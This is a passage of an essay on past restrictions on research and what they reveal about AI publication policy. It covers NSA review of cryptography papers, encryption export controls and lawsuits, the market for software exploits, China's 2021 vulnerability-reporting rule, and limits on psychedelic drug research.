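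The NSA also had a less public influence on research through grants. From 1977 the National Science Foundation, which funds university science, sent the agency cryptography proposals for comment. The NSA approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to an internal history, his proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". In 1980 Inman objected to new proposals from Rivest and Adleman. The foundation funded both, but Adleman's grant required him to submit any results that might need classifying and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a different version.

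Inman also sought a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act. According to the NSA history, the bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

### The voluntary review

Without a law, the NSA had to rely on persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. None obtained a security clearance for the work.

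In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary system instead. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency could ask for changes, cuts or a delay. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals could also ignore the request.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two. Wallerstein reports that everyone was satisfied with how those two cases ended, but doesn't say what the authors changed, if anything. The field was producing fewer than 100 papers a year, so if the review had been running for about a year, the agency was probably seeing nearly half of them or more. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman put the approval rate at about 93%, which would mean the agency objected to roughly one paper in fourteen. *Paper on Codes Is Sent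 Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff 1989), a *New York Times* report, gives that percentage but not the number of papers reviewed.

Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the proposal. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge of real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory. Some mathematicians also refused to take part, though Markoff does not say how many. The invitation came with some pressure. The television programme *Cryptography* (The MacNeil-Lehrer Report, 1982) reported that Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, had twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they didn't practise it themselves.

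The low rate of objections may mean that dangerous papers were rare, or that people with sensitive results kept them from the NSA. The agency worried about the second possibility and feared that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, particularly because the journal and the NSA would be reading it at the same time.

In 1989 one reader was enough to defeat a request not to publish a paper. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had written about fast encryption in software, and Xerox executives said that the NSA had asked the company not to publish the paper. The agency said it had no record of reviewing it. One of the colleagues checking the draft gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. Merkle disagreed with Gilmore's decision, but Gilmore had made no promise to Xerox or the NSA, and no criminal charges or lawsuit followed. When Gilmore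 posted Merkle's *A Software Encryption Function* (1989), he cited the export regulations under which he considered the post legal.

Inman recalled that the review lasted about a decade and "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

### Export controls

Export law had far more effect than the review. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. The rules also covered technical data. According to the National Academies report *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials had applied them to academic research presented at open meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might be in the audience.

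By the 1990s the dividing line for exporting most software from the United States was an encryption key of 40 bits, or binary digits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many as a 40-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed it would have found a 40-bit key in about three seconds. American companies often sold products with strong encryption at home and 40-bit versions abroad, including the Netscape and Microsoft web browsers.

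The NSA maintained that the controls did little harm. In written answers to the journalist Joe Abernathy, which he circulated as *The NSA Papers* (1992), it said it approved over 90% of the export licences referred to it. That figure leaves out products that companies weakened before applying or never tried to export. The agency also told Abernathy that it had never tried to weaken the Data Encryption Standard, the government-approved code that banks used. But Corrigan-Gibbs reports, citing declassified documents, that the NSA had tried to persuade IBM, which designed the code, to cut its key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56. This is a reason to treat the agency's other assurances with some caution.

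In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products if they submitted plans for products with key recovery, which lets someone other than the user obtain the key. In January 2000 the administration dropped most restrictions on retail and open-source software. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the rules still in place: a review before sale, reports afterwards, and licences that let officials examine sales to foreign governments and armies.

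### A program in a book, and two lawsuits

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users public-key encryption. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years over a possible breach of export law and closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

Zimmermann's supporters also found a gap in the rules, which required a licence to export the program as a file but not as a printed book. In 1995, MIT Press published a book of PGP's source code, the version that programmers write and read. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. The books were a lawful protest, much as Gilmore believed his posting to be. The original release of PGP is the clearest candidate for open defiance, but no court ever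 ruled on whether it was illegal.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence. In 1996 a federal district court held that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. After the Commerce Department took over and issued new rules, the court reached the same conclusion about them. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one. It found that the rules applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials almost unlimited discretion, and lacked safeguards such as firm deadlines and access to a judge. The panel stressed that its decision covered only encryption source code and did not make all software protected speech.

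The Ninth Circuit withdrew that decision less than five months later, in September 1999, so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. It then sent the case back to the district court after the government relaxed the rules. Bernstein challenged the remaining rules, but the district court dismissed the case in 2003, after government lawyers gave assurances that they would not enforce those rules against what he was doing.

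Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he needed a licence to export the code in electronic form, but not to export a printed chapter containing it. A district court ruled against him in 1998. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the question of whether the export rules were constitutional back to the district court because the rules had changed.

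The two cases leave open whether the government may restrict code, although people often cite them as proof that it may not. The most sweeping appellate decision no longer counts as precedent, and the one that still does had not struck down any restriction. Mark and Scher add that later courts have considered how much a program does as well as what it expresses.

### Did the controls drive the industry abroad?

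*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) is a George Washington University survey that counted encryption products made outside the United States. It updated a list that researchers had been compiling since 1993.

| Outside the United States | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries making them | 29 | 35 |
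| Makers and distributors | 474 | 512 |
| Products from the United Kingdom | 119 | 139 |
| Products from Germany | 76 | 104 |
| Products from Japan | 6 | 18 |

At least 167 of the 805 foreign products used encryption stronger than the 56-bit standard. The researchers judged foreign products to be, on average, about as good as American ones.

The counts show that buyers abroad could get strong encryption without an American supplier. They are much weaker evidence that export controls caused the growth. Online commerce was expanding everywhere, and companies would have wanted encryption for it under any rules. The researchers were also looking mainly for new foreign products and found the 149 additions in three weeks, so some of the increase may reflect a better search. They did not update the American list, which had 963 products in 1997, so they could not compare American and foreign growth.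 Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the survey. Hoffman and colleagues left the cause of the growth to future research.

The histories of individual companies are better evidence. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, got into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and within a few years it had half of the European market. Foreign competitors advertised their freedom from American rules. Some American companies, including Sun and RSA, bought expertise abroad and left it there so that they could ship products from countries with looser controls. This relocation was legal. Export controls probably moved some business abroad, though nobody has shown how much of the foreign industry they created. That industry outlasted the controls. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*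 (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) described encryption products for sale or free download all over the world.

### The mathematicians who had found it first

British government mathematicians invented public-key methods before the Americans did. James Ellis, at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, suggested in 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the same method as RSA, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found one very similar to Diffie and Hellman's. All of it stayed secret until December 1997, by which time two of the American patents on public-key methods had just expired, according to UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000).

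The secrecy succeeded in keeping employees quiet. For over twenty years, the public did not learn who had invented the methods first, even though the inventors had a strong reason to speak up. Williamson said he had felt bad when others discovered the solution. Ellis died a few weeks before the announcement.

The secrecy kept the methods from outsiders for only a few years. Diffie and Hellman published six years after Ellis had the idea and two years after Williamson's method, and RSA appeared four years after Cocks's version. The NSA, which already regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, acknowledged that they had worked it out without access to secret material. Counterfactual possession was therefore high, meaning that people outside the agencies were going to find these methods soon, whatever the agencies did. During those few years, everyone else had to wait for researchers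 to repeat work that the British had already done.

### Does restricting ideas fail?

Attempts to contain public-key cryptography failed, but they were too weak to support the usual lesson that governments cannot restrict ideas. The NSA reacted only after Diffie and Hellman had published. It never got the law it wanted, and its review relied on authors' voluntary cooperation. We can't tell how many researchers would have obeyed a criminal ban that began before the discovery, though the British case suggests that such a ban would also have had to restrain independent inventors.

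The controls on finished products were stronger and had more effect. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, and for much of the 1990s exported browsers came with weak 40-bit encryption. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the controls "futile" because anyone abroad could download the code for strong encryption, but this applied only to people who knew what they needed and were willing to install it. Inman later said that foreigners had adopted strong encryption much more slowly than he had feared, but he attributed this to a lack of demand. If he is right, the controls were only partly responsible for the delay.

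Encryption also had a large lawful market. Americans could use strong encryption at home and researchers could study it openly, so neither had much reason to hide. Nobody needed a black market in a program that was free to download. Software companies could comply with the rules by selling a weaker version, or move some of the work abroad. The banks and software companies that wanted strong encryption also had the money and standing to lobby publicly against the rules.

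AI companies also have a large lawful market, and would probably fight restrictions on their products in much the same way. The comparison is weaker for the most capable models, which need scarce chips. PGP ran on a home computer, so one person could publish it and thousands could use it the same day.

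## Software vulnerabilities: a research field with a real market

Unlike a free encryption program, knowledge of a software flaw is most valuable when few people have it, and buyers pay large sums for it, both legally and illegally. If restricting research creates black markets anywhere, it should do so in this field.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. The software's maker, or vendor, fixes a flaw by issuing a patch. A zero-day is a newly discovered vulnerability that has no patch yet, so even careful users have no direct defence against it.

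### What a researcher can do with a flaw

Some researchers practise full disclosure, publishing everything they know about a flaw as soon as they know it. This warns users and pushes the vendor to hurry, but it also gives attackers the details. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes later. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes some common deadlines. Google's researchers give vendors 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. HackerOne, a company that handles reports for other organisations, sets a final limit of 180 days in its public programmes.

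Coordinated disclosure is a mild restraint on publication that researchers mostly impose on themselves. It took years of argument to establish, and some who now champion it were once openly hostile to outsiders who reported flaws.

Many vendors now also pay for vulnerability reports through schemes called bug bounties. Netscape offered 1,000 dollars in 1995, but few vendors copied it for more than a decade. In 2021, US companies paid researchers in China 4.2 million dollars through a single bounty platform. That was about a tenth of the platform's total, which implies a total of roughly 44 million dollars.

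### Three kinds of buyer

The Register (2007) reported that people in the trade already distinguished three markets for software flaws. In the legitimate market, security companies buy a flaw, protect their customers against it and tell the software's vendor. Sales to governments form a grey market, because governments probably won't tell the vendor and the seller doesn't know what they will do with the flaw. In the black market, the buyers are criminals.

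The best early price list comes from a seller. Charlie Miller, an American security researcher, collected estimates from brokers, security companies and press reports. Miller (2007), in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, lists prices that include these:

| Item | Price in US dollars | Buyer or source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in Mozilla's software | 500 | Mozilla's own bounty |
| Flaws bought by two security companies | 2,000–10,000 | A researcher at another security company |
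| Exploit for a Windows image format | 4,000 | Sold underground, according to an antivirus company |
| Exploit for Windows Vista | 50,000 | An antivirus company |
| Exploit for Internet Explorer | 60,000–120,000 | A security researcher |
| "Some exploits" | 200,000–250,000 | A government official, on what "some people" pay |

The Vista figure was the asking price of an anonymous hacker offering the flaw on a Romanian web forum, according to an article quoted in *Business Models for Discovering Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2007). Both criminal prices are far below the highest figures in the table, so a researcher looking for the most money had no obvious reason to break the law.

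Prices have risen sharply since then. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised 5 to 7 million dollars for the means to break into an iPhone, and in October 2025 Apple doubled its top bounty to 2 million. Advertised prices are only a rough guide to what sellers receive, because few sellers disclose what they were paid.

### How Miller sold an exploit

Miller did publish his. In June 2005 he found a flaw in a common Linux program that let an attacker break in over a network. He had worked for the NSA for five years, so in November he submitted his finding to the agency for prepublication review. He and the agency argued over whether it was classified until July 2006, when the agency cleared it.

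That same day Miller began trying to sell the exploit to the government through a friend's company, which took a 10% cut. One organisation offered $10,000. He asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he suspected he should have asked for more. But this buyer wanted the exploit to work on a particular version of Linux, which it didn't yet do, and Miller had to hand over the code so that the buyer could try to adapt it.

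Two weeks later the buyer was still testing and Miller was getting nervous. He posted a hash of the exploit, a digital fingerprint that does not reveal the code, on a public mailing list so that he could prove he already had it if the buyer claimed the discovery as its own. He then accepted 50,000 dollars, to be paid whether or not the exploit worked on that version, and a cheque arrived in September.

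Miller's second attempt to sell a flaw failed. In January 2007 an acquaintance asked him to help sell one in Microsoft PowerPoint. Miller guessed it might fetch 50,000 dollars from a government or 20,000 from a company, and he agreed on 12,000 with a foreign security company. Microsoft patched the flaw 24 days after the acquaintance found it, before the deal closed.

Miller found it difficult to demonstrate an exploit to a buyer, although the possibility of a demonstration should, in theory, make exploits easier to sell than ideas. If he ran the exploit on his own machine, the buyer might suspect that he had rigged it, and if he ran it on the buyer's, the buyer could record the attack and copy it. He proposed that the two sides meet in person. The buyer would install the software from their own discs on a computer the seller had brought, and the seller would break into it over a cable and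 then take the computer home. Miller admitted that this was slow and expensive, and that a seller with sophisticated hardware could still cheat.

Describing the flaw could also help a buyer find it without paying. If a seller said that an exploit worked reliably on a certain program without a password, the buyer could search only the small part of the program that runs before anyone logs in. A buyer who paid for exclusive rights couldn't make the seller forget the flaw or easily prove that the seller had sold it again. Dave Aitel, whose company bought vulnerabilities, told a reporter that "sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not."

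Miller managed his one sale largely because he and the buyer had contacts in common. The obstacles he describes should hinder the sale of research ideas even more. If selling a working exploit legally took this much trust, an underground trade in unpublished algorithms would be harder still.

### Did restraint create the trade?

The trade in exploits arose without a ban on publishing them. Miller includes public disclosure of a flaw, without telling the vendor, among the ordinary choices of a researcher in 2007. Hackers had swapped exploits for as long as exploits had existed, mostly for prestige. Money became involved later, when companies, governments and criminals wanted to buy them.

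The buyers wanted secrecy because a flaw loses its value when it becomes public. *Vulnerability Bazaar* (McKinney, 2007) describes exclusive knowledge as a main part of the price. A spy agency that pays for a way into a phone doesn't want the manufacturer to fix the flaw a week later. Sellers therefore keep quiet to get paid, so the buyer's money acts as a private restraint on publication.

Miller did face a publication restraint. The NSA's review kept him from publishing or selling for more than eight months. He was then free to publish, but chose to sell.

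The trade offended some researchers. Zalewski (2007), a well-known security researcher, supported paying people for their research but thought that secretly selling an exploit to a foreigner with no legitimate use for it went against hackers' core values. George (2007) replied on the same public mailing list that if vendors paid a reasonable fee, many conscientious researchers would sell legitimately even when the black market paid more. That prediction is plausible and is roughly the theory behind bug bounties, but he offered no evidence for it.

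Legal threats could still have a smaller effect by pushing some researchers towards private buyers. Measuring this would require sales figures from before and after a new restriction, which brokers do not publish. The evidence is better on how threats affect researchers who want to publish.

### Legal threats and safe harbours

In 2000 a music-industry group invited the public to break its copy-protection technology. Edward Felten of Princeton and his colleagues succeeded and wrote a paper about it. In April 2001 the industry warned them that publishing might expose them to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law against circumventing copy protection. They withdrew the paper from a workshop and went to court to establish their right to publish. They presented it at a larger conference that August, after the industry said it had never intended to sue. The threat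 delayed publication by about four months and brought the paper far more attention than it would otherwise have had.

Felten had the support of a university and lawyers willing to take his case, but others have less protection. Scott and colleagues mention a German researcher who came under investigation after finding flaws in a political campaign's app, and a reporter whom the state of Missouri threatened with legal action after he discovered that a government website exposed thousands of Social Security numbers. A researcher can avoid such threats by quietly selling a flaw to a broker instead of reporting it, so vendors that threaten people who report flaws may be encouraging that trade. These cases do not show how often that happens.

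Export controls can deter researchers too. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on military and dual-use goods, added tools for creating and operating "intrusion software" to their control list. The aim was to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments, but security researchers feared they would need a licence to send an exploit to a foreign vendor. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015 because of the legal uncertainty. As with encryption, the people affected lobbied publicly, and in 2017 they won exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

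Governments have also begun to offer safe harbours, which are promises not to punish researchers who follow certain rules. In September 2020 the US cybersecurity agency ordered federal agencies to set up programmes for outsiders to report flaws, and in May 2022 the Justice Department said it would not charge researchers acting in good faith with computer crimes. Europe was slower, and by April 2022 only four of the European Union's 27 members had adopted a national policy on coordinated disclosure.

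These promises make honest reporting less risky, but bounties also pay for it, and they have attracted reports. The Zero Day Initiative, one of the two security companies' buying programmes in Miller's table, had 532 registered researchers and bought 82 vulnerabilities in 2006. That year Microsoft patched at least 17 flaws that had come through the two programmes, up from 11 the year before. Nobody knows how many of the finders would otherwise have sold to a government or a criminal, and how many would have reported the flaw for free.

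Governments can pay more than software companies for the most valuable flaws, as the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian said in a 2012 conference speech (Cluley 2012, *Google and Microsoft can't outbid the US govt*). But few flaws reach that part of the market. SNOSoft, a broker that Miller consulted, received around five submissions a day and completed one or two expensive deals a month, so it sold roughly one in a hundred. Bounties do not have to beat the NSA's price to attract the rest. They probably work well for ordinary flaws and poorly for the few exploits that intelligence agencies want most.

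### China's 2021 reporting rule

China's case is closer to an experiment, because the government restricted publication by one of the world's most productive groups of security researchers. In 2017, Chinese teams won nearly 80% of the prize money at Pwn2Own, an international hacking contest in Vancouver. By 2018 the government had barred Chinese researchers from such contests abroad, and a domestic one opened in Chengdu that November.

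China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect in September 2021. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Nobody may publish details before the vendor has a fix, except by arrangement with the vendor and the ministry. The regulations also forbid exaggerating a flaw's severity. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), they also forbid releasing code that shows how to exploit a flaw.

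Researchers may still tell a foreign vendor about a flaw, but a vendor that does business in China must then tell the ministry, usually before it has had time to write a patch. The ministry must pass its information to the police ministry and to China's national emergency-response centre. Cary and Del Rosso found that the centre's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The rule therefore keeps flaws from the public while giving the state early access to them.

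The rule is also vague. Scott and colleagues note that it does not specify which companies count as providers, how serious a flaw must be, or how closely an individual can work with a company before the duty applies to them too. They suggest the vagueness may be deliberate, since it lets officials enforce the rule when it suits them. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) still list the rule among China's main cybersecurity laws in the legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026*.

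The first apparent punishment came within months. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, discovered a flaw in Log4j, a free software component used in millions of systems. He reported it privately to the volunteers who maintained it, as coordinated disclosure requires. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not told the government promptly. Officials may have relied on the partnership contract instead of the new rule, but other companies would almost certainly have seen the suspension as a warning.

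#### Counting the reports

Scott and colleagues tested whether the rule reduced the supply of Chinese research. Vendors usually credit the people who report flaws, so they collected those credits from Microsoft, Apple, Red Hat, VMware and F5 and identified the country of each credited organisation. They looked for a break in the data at three dates: July 2020, when a draft of the reporting duty became public; July 2021, when the government published the final rule; and September 2021, when it took effect.

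Apple and VMware showed no significant change, and F5's records contained no credits to Chinese organisations. Chinese credits at Red Hat had been rising since August 2020, after an unexplained fall in 2017.

At Microsoft, by contrast, credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed low. A statistical model based on earlier credits and on reports from other countries predicted about 27 a month, but the average was about 11. The estimated fall was 61%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 86%.

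The fall came more than a year before the rule took effect, so the timing does not fit the rule very well. One company, Qihoo 360, accounted for most of the fall, with 691 credits before July 2020 and 11 afterwards. The US government had put Qihoo on a trade blacklist on 5 June 2020, and Scott and colleagues think this explains the fall better than the Chinese rule does. For about five months, credits to individuals and anonymous finders, and reports with no credit, rose by a similar amount. Qihoo may have kept reporting for a while without its name attached, or Microsoft may have been working through older reports.

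Benincasa (2024), in *From World Champions to State Assets*, suggests a simpler cause. Yuki Chen, who made nearly 70% of the reports that Qihoo's best team sent to Microsoft, left in 2020 with several colleagues and founded Cyber Kunlun. Qihoo's reports then fell sharply, while Cyber Kunlun's rose steadily. From 2021 to 2023, the new company made over 40% of Chinese reports to Microsoft, and Chen ranked first on Microsoft's list of researchers for three years.

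This explains why Qihoo's number fell so suddenly, but it explains less well why Chinese credits overall stayed low, since Scott and colleagues found that no other company filled the gap. The two explanations may be connected, because a blacklisting is a good reason to leave a company. Either way, the largest fall in the data probably had little to do with the publication rule, and it shows that one person changing jobs can easily look like a national trend.

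Benincasa found that Chinese researchers supplied 27% of all reports to Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android system from 2017 to 2023. That period includes more than two years after the rule took effect, but the figure combines the years before and after, so it cannot show whether the share fell. Some leading Chinese researchers did keep reporting, though. Chen was still at the top of Microsoft's list, and Zinuo Han was among the few people Google singled out for praise in 2022 and 2023.

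#### What disappeared from view

Cary and Del Rosso did find a sharp decline in public information inside China. From 2018 to 2020, a database run by the national emergency-response centre listed a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that operate factories and power plants. In 2022 it listed ten. Many of the missing flaws probably still existed. The centre should have received them from the ministry and published them once the vendors had issued patches. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry was not telling the vendors about them. One foreign company that complied with the rule told them it now received far fewer reports from China and heard nothing from the ministry about flaws that others had found in its products.

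The intelligence ministry also runs its own database, which companies join voluntarily. It had 15 corporate partners in 2016 and 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership requirements that these companies employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and hand over at least 1,955 flaws a year. These totals assume that every company meets its quota. They do not measure the effect of the 2021 rule, because the scheme began before it.

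Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and called the rule a "likely" cause, based on less than a year of data. Experts told Insurance Journal (2025) that China's hacking breakthroughs had become harder to see since the data laws took effect, and that outsiders now often learned of a new technique only when someone used it on a victim.

So far the Chinese rule seems to have increased closed research, which the state can use, without stopping researchers from reporting vulnerabilities to the biggest foreign vendors. It did not obviously create a black market, but Cary and Del Rosso left illegal trade out of their study, and illegal sales would not appear in any count of credited reports.

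The one known case of clandestine work came to light in 2023. The Chinese retailer Pinduoduo had set up a team of about 100 engineers and managers to find flaws in Android phones so that it could spy on its customers and competitors. Benincasa considers this a breach of the rule, but the company faced no penalty. Its motive was commercial, and it would have wanted to hide the team under any publication policy.

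The law firm Linklaters warns in *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* that China's two-day reporting deadline conflicts with American export controls on vulnerability information. A company with offices in both countries could be fined in China for reporting too late or prosecuted in the United States for reporting too soon.

### How long an exploit stays secret

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only if attackers don't find it on their own. Miller cites Eric Rescorla, who argued that a second person was very unlikely to find the same flaw, and Andy Ozment, who argued that the chance was considerable. Microsoft patched the PowerPoint flaw during Miller's negotiations, which suggests that someone else had found it too.

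Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, later obtained much better data. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), they studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its vulnerability became public. In a typical year, outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a stockpile. If that rate held steady, outsiders would have discovered about a quarter of the stockpile after five years.

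The exploits came from one group, which may have chosen flaws that were unusually hard to find. Even so, the result suggests that buyers can keep a good exploit secret for years. It also means that reporting a flaw to the vendor often protects users much sooner than they would otherwise have been protected.

Publication can also make vendors act sooner. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in a 2010 study that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to issue a patch at any given moment. Cary and Del Rosso cite an estimate by the security company Mandiant that the average time between disclosure and a patch was nine days in 2018–19.

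### Why AI research is different

AI researchers have borrowed many of these arguments. Some who released text generators that could produce fake news argued that attackers would build their own anyway, and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments often work for software but often fail for AI.

Publishing a software flaw helps defenders because they can usually fix it. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe add that attackers could probably have found the flaw themselves, since finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery. In the RAND data, however, other people seldom found a particular flaw within a year, though an attacker who misses one flaw can look for another.

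Many misuses of AI exploit the way people behave. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Warning everyone to distrust familiar voices would make every honest call more difficult.

The same problem arises with locks. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Publishing such flaws was normal in his field, but locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system in every building that had one.

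Software that detects AI-generated material might serve as a kind of patch, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. When the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, filtered out the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the developers retrained the detector on many new examples. A detector for cloned voices might also have to monitor private calls, and it would flag some genuine calls.

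Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so this is not a general argument for secrecy. Some companies have withheld AI models because they can find software flaws. The conclusion applies less to models with this ability, because vendors can patch those flaws like any others if somebody reports them in time.

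## Controlled drugs: lawful research shrank while illicit chemistry grew

Drug prohibition is the standard example of a ban that created a black market. LSD dealers have no lawful buyers, unlike researchers with software exploits, who can often find one. Drug laws also restrict research, because scientists need samples of the banned drugs they study. But the laws control substances and barely restrict publishing, so scientists lost access to their materials while illegal makers could still read the journals.

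### What the drug laws restrict

Schedule I, the strictest American category, is for drugs that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) considers to have "no currently accepted medical use and a high potential for abuse" (quoted in Howard, 2026, *FDA moves to fast-track review of psilocybin and methylone for mental health*). It includes LSD, MDMA (ecstasy) and psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms. Scientists may still work with these drugs if they have a DEA registration, secure storage and a licensed supplier. Studies on people also need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and an ethics board. The definition is partly circular, because a drug stays in Schedule I until somebody demonstrates a medical use, and being in Schedule I makes it hard to run the trials that could demonstrate one.

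Matthew Johnson, an American psychiatry professor, has run studies with psilocybin, cocaine and methamphetamine. He found psilocybin by far the hardest to study because it is in Schedule I, while the other two are in the looser Schedule II. In *The Absurd Government Bureaucracy Holding Back Psychedelic Research*, published by The Illusion of Consensus, he recalls waiting between six months and more than a year for approvals after he had funding, partly because some agencies would not approve a study until others had. The outlet campaigns for looser rules, but Johnson's comparison is useful because he has worked under both schedules.

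Other countries have similar rules because of the 1971 UN Convention on Psychotropic Substances. The convention allows the drugs in its own Schedule I to be used only for "scientific and very limited medical purposes", by authorised people in approved establishments. In Britain in 2013, a hospital needed about a year and many thousands of pounds to get a licence. Three hospitals had one, although any hospital could stock heroin, which has a recognised medical use there.

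In *Illegal Drugs Laws* (2015), the British psychopharmacologist David Nutt blames drug controls for the "censoring of life science and medical research". None of these rules forbids publishing a paper, but Nutt's complaint is about access, since a laboratory that can't get a drug has no results to publish. A supplier once asked him for at least £100,000 for 100 doses of psilocybin.

The American chemist Alexander Shulgin tested how much drug chemistry the law still allowed people to publish. In 1991 he and his wife Ann published *PiHKAL*, which gave instructions for making well over a hundred psychoactive compounds, and it stayed on sale. When the DEA raided his laboratory in 1994, it pursued him over drug samples he was holding. He paid a fine and gave up his licence to work with Schedule I drugs.

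### Why the trials stopped

More than 40,000 people took LSD under medical or research supervision between 1950 and 1965, mostly in the hope that it would help with psychiatric problems such as alcoholism and neurosis. Congress created Schedule I in 1970, and some lines of research then disappeared. *The psychedelic afterglow phenomenon*, a systematic review of how people feel in the month after taking a psychedelic, found seven eligible papers from 1958 to 1971, none from 1972 to 1998, and 45 from 1999 to August 2021. The topic is narrow, so the gap does not mean that all psychedelic research stopped. But *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* searched more broadly and also found that publication stayed low for decades, which it blames on prohibition.

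The dates don't fit that explanation very well. Oram (2016), in *Prohibited or regulated?*, examined the FDA's files and found that the government never prohibited LSD research. Most of the decline in that research came before 1970.

| Date | What changed | Lawful LSD research in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Sponsors of drug trials must send the FDA safety data and a research plan | The manufacturer, Sandoz, sponsors 17 investigators |
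| 1965 | Congress bans LSD except for approved research and personal possession | Still growing, to about 70 programmes by early 1966 |
| April 1966 | Sandoz withdraws its sponsorship | Nine programmes left |
| 1968 | Congress bans personal possession | Continues on a small scale |
| 1970 | LSD enters Schedule I | Dwindles, and stops in the mid-1970s |

Nearly nine-tenths of the programmes ended within weeks of Sandoz's decision, four years before Schedule I existed. Public alarm about recreational LSD may well have influenced the company, so politics probably played a part. But the FDA considered the programmes worthwhile and worked with two other federal agencies to save some of them.

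Company secrecy could also stop a researcher. Harold Abramson, a New York psychiatrist, had studied LSD since 1951. In 1963 Sandoz limited its supply to hospital researchers with government backing and stopped supplying him. The FDA told Abramson that he could sponsor his own work, but the application required chemical and manufacturing data that only Sandoz had. Sandoz refused to share them, and the FDA eventually ended his permission to use the drug.

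Hall (2021), in *Why was early therapeutic research on psychedelic drugs abandoned?*, attributes the abandonment partly to the failure of controlled trials to match the early claims, and also to tighter regulation and drug companies' lack of interest in paying for trials. Psychedelics are hard to test against a placebo because patients can usually tell which one they have taken. Bonson (2017), in *Regulation of human research with LSD in the United States (1949-1987)*, reports that many investigators in the 1960s did not meet scientific and federal standards.

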